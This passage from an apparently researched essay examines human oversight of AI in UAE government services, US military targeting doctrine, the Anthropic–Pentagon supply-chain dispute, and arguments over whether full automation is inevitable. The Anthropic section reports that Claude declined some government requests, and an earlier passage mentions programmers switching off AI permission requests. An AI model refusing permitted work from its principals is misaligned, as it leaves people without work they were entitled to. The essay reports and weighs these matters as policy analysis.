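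The wording determines what counts towards the 50%. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, thinks the target is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists. He says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that concerns about trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. For example, an insurer that gave every clerk a drafting assistant could say that AI supported 100% of its claims, even though people still decided all of them.

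### What already runs, and who approves it

In October, WAM published a survey of working systems, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Most of the systems that complete transactions belong to individual emirates, not the federal government. Ajman renewed a trade licence with an AI agent in July, which it called a first for the country. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services "autonomous" in under 90 days. But 13 of the 16 rely on one system for reconciling payments, so the agents probably make fewer kinds of decision than one would expect from 16 services.

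Abu Dhabi has gone further with AutoGov, a feature of its public services app that renews certain licences and books medical appointments without waiting for a request. Lacsina (2025), in *Abu Dhabi unveils world’s first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025*, says users can choose how much it does automatically. Citizens therefore set the level of autonomy, which Feng and colleagues described as a design decision.

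The federal government's first four agents, launched in May, are more modest. They cover procurement, tax auditing, technical support and "customer happiness". According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), the customer happiness agent finds information for the staff who answer customers, which makes it Tool AI even though it is officially called an agent.

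| System | Status in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | In use for certain renewals and appointments | Users set the level of automation |
| Trade licence renewal, Ajman | First renewal completed in July | The customer responds to a reminder and deals with the assistant |
| Checks on food imports, Abu Dhabi | Pilot in use | Officials make the final decision |
| Four federal agents | Launched in May | Staff use most of them for support |
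| Cabinet AI Advisor | Unveiled in September | Ministers receive recommendations and decide |
| Mira, an assistant for the public | Due from March 2027 | Users approve payments; some procedures need an official |
| Half of federal services and operations | Target for spring 2028 | Depends on the service |

The Abu Dhabi pilot, which uses OpenAI's models, resembles the insurer's drafting assistant. The software compares an application with the rules and cites the rule it used, and an official remains accountable for the decision, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

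Residents tell Mira, the UAE's AI agent, what they need, and it deals with government departments for them. It won't make a payment without the user's prior approval, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). A design guide that the government issued in August also requires agents to get the customer's approval before taking any action. Customers must be able to object or correct mistakes, and an agent must be able to hand a difficult case to an employee who already has all the details. These requirements, described in Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), would have prevented much of what went wrong in Robodebt.

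However, someone who approves their own licence renewal only confirms that they want the licence, whereas an official would check whether the government should grant it. The applicant also has no reason to point out an error in their favour. If no official looks at the case, the only person involved in the decision is the applicant, who stands to gain from approval.

Oversight of these official decisions depends mainly on excluding risky services and monitoring the rest. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said in October that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he also described a central "control tower" that logs everything the federal agents do, while people and other AI systems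 audit them, which puts people on the loop.

Government bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). If agents handled half of them, they would handle over 400,000 a day. Human auditors could examine only a small sample, although, as in the insurance example, a random sample can reveal an error that many cases share.

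Al Olama's strictest rule forbids agents to make any decision that could affect someone's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). The rule is good but hard to apply, because Mira's first services will include work permits, which foreign workers need to keep their jobs. An agent that renews routine permits and sends every doubtful case to an official could probably comply, but one that rejects applications by itself would break the rule.

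### What governments gain

The UAE's decision passes all three tests for a deliberate choice. Its leaders announced it publicly, they knew of alternatives with more oversight, since they excluded 30% of services, and no other government had done this on the same scale. Individual ministers have less freedom because their assessments depend on whether they carry it out.

Saving money is one official aim, and it clearly drove Robodebt. The evidence for this motive is weaker in the UAE. The country's industry minister said AI had saved his department about 14,600 staff hours a year, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026). That is the working time of seven or eight full-time employees, which is a useful saving but a weak reason to redesign a government.

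Speed and prestige seem to matter more. Officials repeatedly say that the UAE will be the first or the fastest, and Al Olama told a government retreat in May that early adopters were "poised to lead global governance and competitiveness indexes" (Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026)). Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that other Gulf states will probably feel compelled to match the plan. This competitive pressure is milder than the insurer's, because a government that drops in a ranking doesn't go out of business, though officials whose careers depend on the ranking may act as if it would.

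Technology companies also have a lot to gain. Nine companies will help train federal employees to use agents, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). Seven of them are also listed as FedAI partners in WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى*. Employees will therefore learn when to use agents partly from firms that profit when agents are used. OpenAI has a five-year agreement with the Emirati company Inception42 to promote its agent platform in government, business and education. This doesn't prove that suppliers brought about the policy, but they have little reason to recommend a slower one.

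Governments might also want to depend less on their staff. Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026) reports that when the UAE announced its plan, a partner at the consultancy EY-Parthenon praised agents for removing "human bandwidth as the bottleneck". Mohammad Al Gergawi, who leads the project, says that agents make people more capable and don't replace them, and training 80,000 employees is consistent with that. The UAE therefore offers little support so far for the theory that AI will make states need their citizens less.

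The last possible incentive is that software makes it easier to avoid blame. In the Dutch case, almost every branch of the state shared responsibility. This is evidence about the effect of automation, but neither scandal shows that officials automated decisions to escape responsibility. Al Olama, by contrast, says that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible if the agent harms a citizen. That assigns responsibility more clearly than blaming the machine does, but Australians also knew which department had sent their debt notices, and it still took years to stop the notices.

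### Courts, elections and the right to a human

Tribunals repeatedly ruled against Robodebt's income averaging long before the government stopped using it in 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commission's recommendations suggest that the practice continued because a person could win an appeal without changing anything for the next person with the same false debt. The commission called for a system for publishing first rulings on important social security questions, another for bringing significant cases to senior officials' attention, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

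Politics had more effect, but the effect came late. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, after the model had been in use for seven years. Australia's Royal Commission was an election promise, according to the government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission reported in July 2023, more than three years after the scheme had ended.

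Changing the law takes longer still. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, public access to the algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider action on the proposals about automated decisions. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) shows that the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on the rules in January 2025.

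The European data protection rules on automated decisions should help people when a machine cuts off their benefits. The rules are less certain to help a parent when a model only selects them for investigation, because an official may make the decision that harms them.

The UAE lacks the electoral check because hereditary rulers lead its government. Its desire for prestige may partly replace that check. Leaders who call their project a model for the world have a strong reason to avoid a public disaster, but also a reason to keep smaller failures quiet.

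The kind of service probably makes the biggest difference. When an agent fails to renew a passport, the applicant notices and complains, and the government gains nothing. But an agent that audits taxes can make errors that bring in money, as Robodebt did, and the people who pay may not notice the mistake.

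## 2012–2026: Armed forces and the human decision to use force

An army has more reason than a benefits office to cut human checks, because an enemy can exploit the time they take. Most victims of a military mistake also live in another country, whereas benefits claimants can vote and go to court. Commanders still have selfish reasons to want a person in charge of a weapon, since a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill their own troops or widen a war.

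### Why an army would let a weapon act alone

Jamming in the war in Ukraine gives armies the clearest reason to let drones strike without final human approval. The pilot of a small radio-controlled drone has to see its camera picture and send commands back, and an enemy can break that link by drowning out the signal. If the army requires a person to approve each strike at the last moment, the drone then can't carry out the strike.

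In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that looks for a target and crashes into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the V2U can operate without radio control and reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, called the drone autonomous. We can't tell from that description how often Russia uses it autonomously.

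Ukraine divided the work differently in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, pick out targets by camera and explode on impact. This works well against parked aircraft, which stay where the operator saw them, but less well against a tank that drives off and hides among other vehicles. Jamming therefore probably creates more pressure for full autonomy when the targets move.

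Jamming also makes each hit more expensive. Suppose a $1,000 drone reaches its target one time in five because it usually loses its signal. Each hit then costs $5,000 and takes a trained pilot five flights, on average. If a $300 guidance unit lets three in five drones finish the attack by themselves, a hit costs about $2,170 and takes fewer than two flights. For an army that is short of pilots, the saved flights may matter more than the money. The American weapons company Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones under a single operator. But someone who directs fifty drones can't study fifty camera pictures at once, so the approvals may be as careless as those of the programmers who clicked through permission requests.

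Sometimes people are too slow. If a ship detects ten missiles 20 kilometres away, each flying a kilometre per second, its crew has 20 seconds to deal with all of them. An officer can decide beforehand to switch on an automatic defence, and can switch it off again, but can't usefully approve each shot.

Armed forces also fear that an enemy will automate first. In 2023, the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, partly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme might hasten decisions about weapons that kill without human approval. People disagree about whether governments with such fears have any choice but to automate.

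### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rules on autonomous weapons date from November 2012, when the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase and still doesn't define it.

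Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who will decide. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable in that shooting down a missile over open sea requires less judgement than attacking a vehicle in a city, but it lets the organisation that wants the weapon define the appropriate level.

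The directive is more exact about procedure. Before a new autonomous weapon can enter formal development, three senior officials have to approve it:

1. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and takes account of risks to people and things that aren't targets.
2. They check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator.
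3. Before the armed forces can use it, three senior officials review it again, this time with evidence from realistic tests, a legal review, trained operators and clear controls for switching it off.
4. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

Some weapons are exempt from this review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle one shot at a time. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive therefore doesn't ban any type of weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the revised version appeared.

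The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones at one such formation, which scatters before they arrive. The drones could search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to it, but then the software would be doing much of the selecting. The directive doesn't settle whether the operator's original choice still covers the attack.

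Some armed forces could already remove the operator but have chosen not to. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still has to approve each attack. Autonomy is a design decision here too, so an army could drop this requirement quickly, perhaps without buying a new weapon.

A larger gap in the directive is that it expressly excludes cyber operations and autonomous systems that aren't weapons. A language model that reads intelligence reports and proposes bombing targets may therefore never undergo the senior review, even though it can influence far more attacks than a single type of drone.

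### The AI-first memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon, which by then also called itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as an agenda for adopting AI at wartime speed. The strategy (Department of War, 2026), headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", aimed to create an "AI-first" fighting force in every part of the military.

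Oversight staff did not grow to match. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Staffing may be better evidence, since the division that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

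In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the manual for deciding what US forces fire at. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts the current practice, in which a person initiates an action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move people from what is usually called "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

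The same manual warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the results. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice and the manual's new chapter is about the future, so the two are consistent. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical, which the official did not specify.

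Another official made a stronger claim, telling NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Directive 3000.09 "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such rule, and it provides a senior review for weapons that can attack without an operator's approval. If US forces do keep a person in the loop every time, that is a practice the Pentagon could change without rewriting the directive.

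A person in the loop may not have much time, either. *The Washington Post* reported that the US military used Anthropic's AI to help find and strike nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, though many officers can review targets at the same time, so each review may have taken longer. The figure illustrates how Tool AI can increase the number of decisions faster than an army can add people to make them, as also happened with code reviewers.

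Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS attributes the error to reportedly outdated data that labelled the school as a military facility. Neither NOTUS nor Bloomberg reports that AI chose the target. Still, an officer who approves a falsely labelled target lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, whether a person or AI compiled the target list. Some targeting experts think AI could help, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging mismatches for a person to examine, which would strengthen human oversight.

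### An overdue directive and a new command

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but treats their progress as a reason for the United States to move faster.

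The order requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. There was no public sign of a revised directive by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The project is named Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, and Hegseth compared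 the longbow to cheap drones that can destroy expensive weapons. The mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the planning memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not authorise it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in Congress looked weak.

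A command with its own budget and career paths will probably make autonomy harder to reverse, because its officers will have a professional interest in showing that unmanned forces work. They won't necessarily be careless, since accidents would damage the command too. But the small office for responsible AI will have much less influence than a four-star general.

Congress may set firmer limits. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add some practical requirements. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill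 would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and proposes a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Another provision would have the Pentagon study whether AI weakens soldiers' essential skills. Mitchell and colleagues have a similar worry about people who oversee agents.

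The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and over the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive. Even if they do, the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to enforce them by checking these weapons, and the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Companies that supply military AI, like Congress and the Pentagon, can try to limit how the armed forces use it. Anthropic tried, which led to the most public dispute so far about who decides how much human control to keep.

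The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

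Anthropic was willing to supply what was in effect Tool AI for war, but not an agent that could kill by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The company didn't object to helping people choose targets, and the military used Claude for this in Iran.

Hegseth's January orders made "any lawful use" a standard condition for suppliers. Anthropic still refused the condition, although it held a $200 million contract and had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks (National Law Review). On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic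 for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*).

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

The Pentagon has a serious case. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily remove the head of a private company who decides what the armed forces may do. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

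There was also a practical worry that a commander might discover a limit on Claude's use in the middle of a battle and have no time to find another system. Anthropic had trained Claude to decline some tasks, and Claude had declined some government requests. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation overseas.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. They are weaker reasons for restricting what other companies can use, although a contractor's system could bring the same limits into military work. The government's lawyers told the California court that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware. If so, the Pentagon will also struggle to establish that a model is reliable enough to choose whom to kill, which was Anthropic's reason for refusing.

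### Two courts, two answers

The courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
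| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. This is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage, but it could still have feared that Claude would refuse an order, since it may have hoped to negotiate that limit away.

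The appeals court in Washington accepted the narrower concern. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority read the law as treating such training as manipulation of the product, even if the company acts in good faith and for a good reason. The court also accepted that a clean break was more practical than reviewing Claude's use system by system.

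Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with hostile acts such as sabotage and did not mean to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must either agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Several lawyers think the ruling reaches well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that would cut off a customer for not paying its bills is now a supply chain risk. The firm adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the cases in which the model refused tasks. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could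 in theory supply updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to reject the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of defence work despite the company's victory in California.

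### What a supplier pays for restraint

Anthropic has been able to bear the financial loss. The appeals court noted that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion, about 4,500 times the size of the lost contract. Anthropic could lose more than the contract, because some defence contractors may stop using Claude altogether rather than work out which of their office software counts as part of a government job. Even so, a company with mostly civilian customers could afford to refuse, while a drone maker that sells only to the armed forces probably couldn't.

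Anthropic's refusal does not seem to have denied the Pentagon advanced AI, since OpenAI signed an agreement the same day or the next. When several companies can supply similar models, one company's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract. The speed of OpenAI's deal doesn't show which limits, if any, OpenAI kept.

Trump's June order directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. Another supplier that wants to set limits now has to consider losing its other government business as well.

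However, the dispute helped bring the question before Congress. Liang links the summer's bills on military AI to senators' concerns about the Pentagon's policies, and describes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as unprecedented coercion. A law would be a stronger restraint than a company's terms of use. It would bind OpenAI and Anthropic equally, so neither would lose a contract by respecting it, and it would answer the Pentagon's complaint that unelected people set the limits.

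### Russia, China and an agreement nobody wrote down

International rules could do for armies what a law would do for suppliers, but the strongest military powers have resisted them. In early September 2026, US and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours in closed talks in Geneva revising a draft UN agreement on autonomous weapons. Fakti.bg, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that they removed a requirement that such weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision that would have required a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, drawing on the same report, says the US and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

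This fits Russia's conduct in Ukraine, where it has deployed the V2U. It is harder to reconcile with US officials' assurances to the public that a human is always in the loop, since US diplomats removed a written duty to have a person check targets. They may have wanted to avoid a rule that would prohibit automatic missile defence, or one that Russia would sign and ignore. Either concern would be a reason to narrow the provision, but not obviously a reason to delete it.

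Other governments also prefer flexible wording. Britain's defence ministry promises "meaningful human control" but intends to achieve it through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels".

In November, countries met again in Geneva to decide what to do with the draft. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The forum works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the countries settled on a two-year process to develop an international instrument, and the experts will also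 recommend whether it should be binding.

In 2018, China told the UN talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. This public position sounds stricter than America's, but the ban may cover very little. China defined these weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that kill regardless of the circumstances. A drone with a working abort command would fall outside that definition, even if it chose its own targets.

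The United States and China have begun to discuss the matter directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

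US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) found that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its written account. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, and without a text neither government has to explain what "involved" means. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or launches a swarm of drones and watches what they do.

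## 2023–2026: The dispute over whether the trend is chosen

Some US defence officials say that a rival may compel them to build autonomous weapons. This is a narrow version of a broader claim, that people have little say in which technologies they end up using. Writers on AI disagree about the broader claim. Some think nobody can prevent full automation, while others blame a few executives and politicians. Some describe a slide that no one decided on, and some expect companies to keep control of their AI because losing control is bad for business.

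### Inventions that arrive when they become possible

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say companies face a "false choice" between building agents that automate whole jobs and building tools that help people do them. They argue that agents will be so much more useful that someone will build them, so a company can only decide whether to build them itself or wait for someone else to do it.

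The three launched Mechanize, a start-up that builds practice environments for training AI. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, the company says it wants to "accelerate progress toward a fully automated economy". Their essay on the future of AI ends with a job advertisement. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Mechanize sells automation, so it benefits when people believe they can't avoid it.

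Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed similar institutions and technologies. The Aztecs already had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

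Competition pushes companies toward AI that can work without people. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, but a manufacturer could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar advantage in virtually every job.

The history of invention is good evidence that no single inventor can hold a technology back, since Héroult would have made his discovery without Hall. It is much weaker evidence about what people do with an invention once they have it. The insurer's three arrangements all use the same model, and the invention of that model doesn't determine whether a clerk sees the payment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

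Barnett and colleagues would reply that those who don't adopt a technology lose to those who do. But they make that claim only for technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they accept that delaying or regulating the use of such a technology may be possible. This concession matters because most people who want human oversight are asking for regulated use.

### What people have managed to do without

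Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have rejected some technologies. They consider human reproductive cloning a counterexample, but a weak one, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply the same electricity. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is as powerful. Many countries built or kept them despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite the United States' attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which it abandoned within about five years as the software spread online.

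They don't discuss biological weapons, which are a harder case for them because several armies had wanted them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling these weapons, and nearly every country has joined. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years after signing. Even so, nothing on the scale of the nuclear arms race followed. One likely reason is that a disease is hard to aim and can infect the side that released it, so a country with other powerful weapons loses little by not having biological ones.

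These cases suggest that restraint is easiest when a technology offers no quick advantage, or when an alternative does nearly the same job. Whether either condition holds for AI depends on the task.

| | Quick advantage for those who go ahead? | Close substitute? | Who suffers when it goes wrong? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | No | Other ways of having children | Mainly the child and the mother | With difficulty |
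| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Other weapons | Possibly everyone | Poorly |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Other power stations | Mostly people nearby | Easily |
| Insurance claims paid or refused without review | Small, unless prices fall sharply | The same AI with a clerk | Mostly policyholders | With access to company records |
| Drones that strike without approval | Large where the enemy jams signals | Often none for moving targets | Civilians and the army's own troops | Hardly at all |

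A company that keeps a human reviewer still gets most of what AI offers. In the earlier example, processing a claim with human review does the same job for $2.20 more. By the standard Barnett and colleagues apply to nuclear power, human review is a fairly close substitute for full automation, so governments should be able to require it. An autonomous drone is more like the nuclear weapon in their argument, because a drone that needs human approval may not work at all once it loses its radio link.

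AI is harder to restrain than nuclear power in one respect. A reactor takes years to build and everyone can see it, whereas a programmer can turn off an AI's requests for permission in seconds.

Restraint can also go too far. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the public backlash against nuclear power is widely thought to have severely held back its potential. A rule that still required a clerk on every claim after AI errors had become rare would be a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

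### A few companies and the governments that help them

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that people can still decline to build AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He calls the present course an "implicit choice". A few huge technology companies want to replace workers and capture a large share of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion. Governments join in because they fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage.

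Aguirre's best argument is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and only a handful make the specialised chips it needs, so a government that wanted to impose limits would know whom to regulate. Thousands of insurers, by contrast, would find it hard to agree. He also lists technologies that governments have limited before, including weapons of mass destruction, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans.

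The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, explains why so few of these people seem to feel responsible. Developers constantly announce that AGI is close, which helps them raise money and adds a "veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't build it, another will. This gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The institute says the Biden and Trump administrations went further by helping American developers with investment, executive powers and a lack of regulation. It adds that in the 1980s, partly from fear of Japan, the United States spent a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme that failed to meet its own goals.

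The institute also doubted that the technology was as powerful as developers claimed, and thought warnings of human extinction, such as Aguirre's, made it look more powerful still. Its doubts about the technology's power now look mistaken. By September 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto treats this as a sign of how far ahead the leading American companies are. But the institute's point about who benefits doesn't depend on the AI being weak, because executives can exaggerate their lack of choice even about a technology that works very well.

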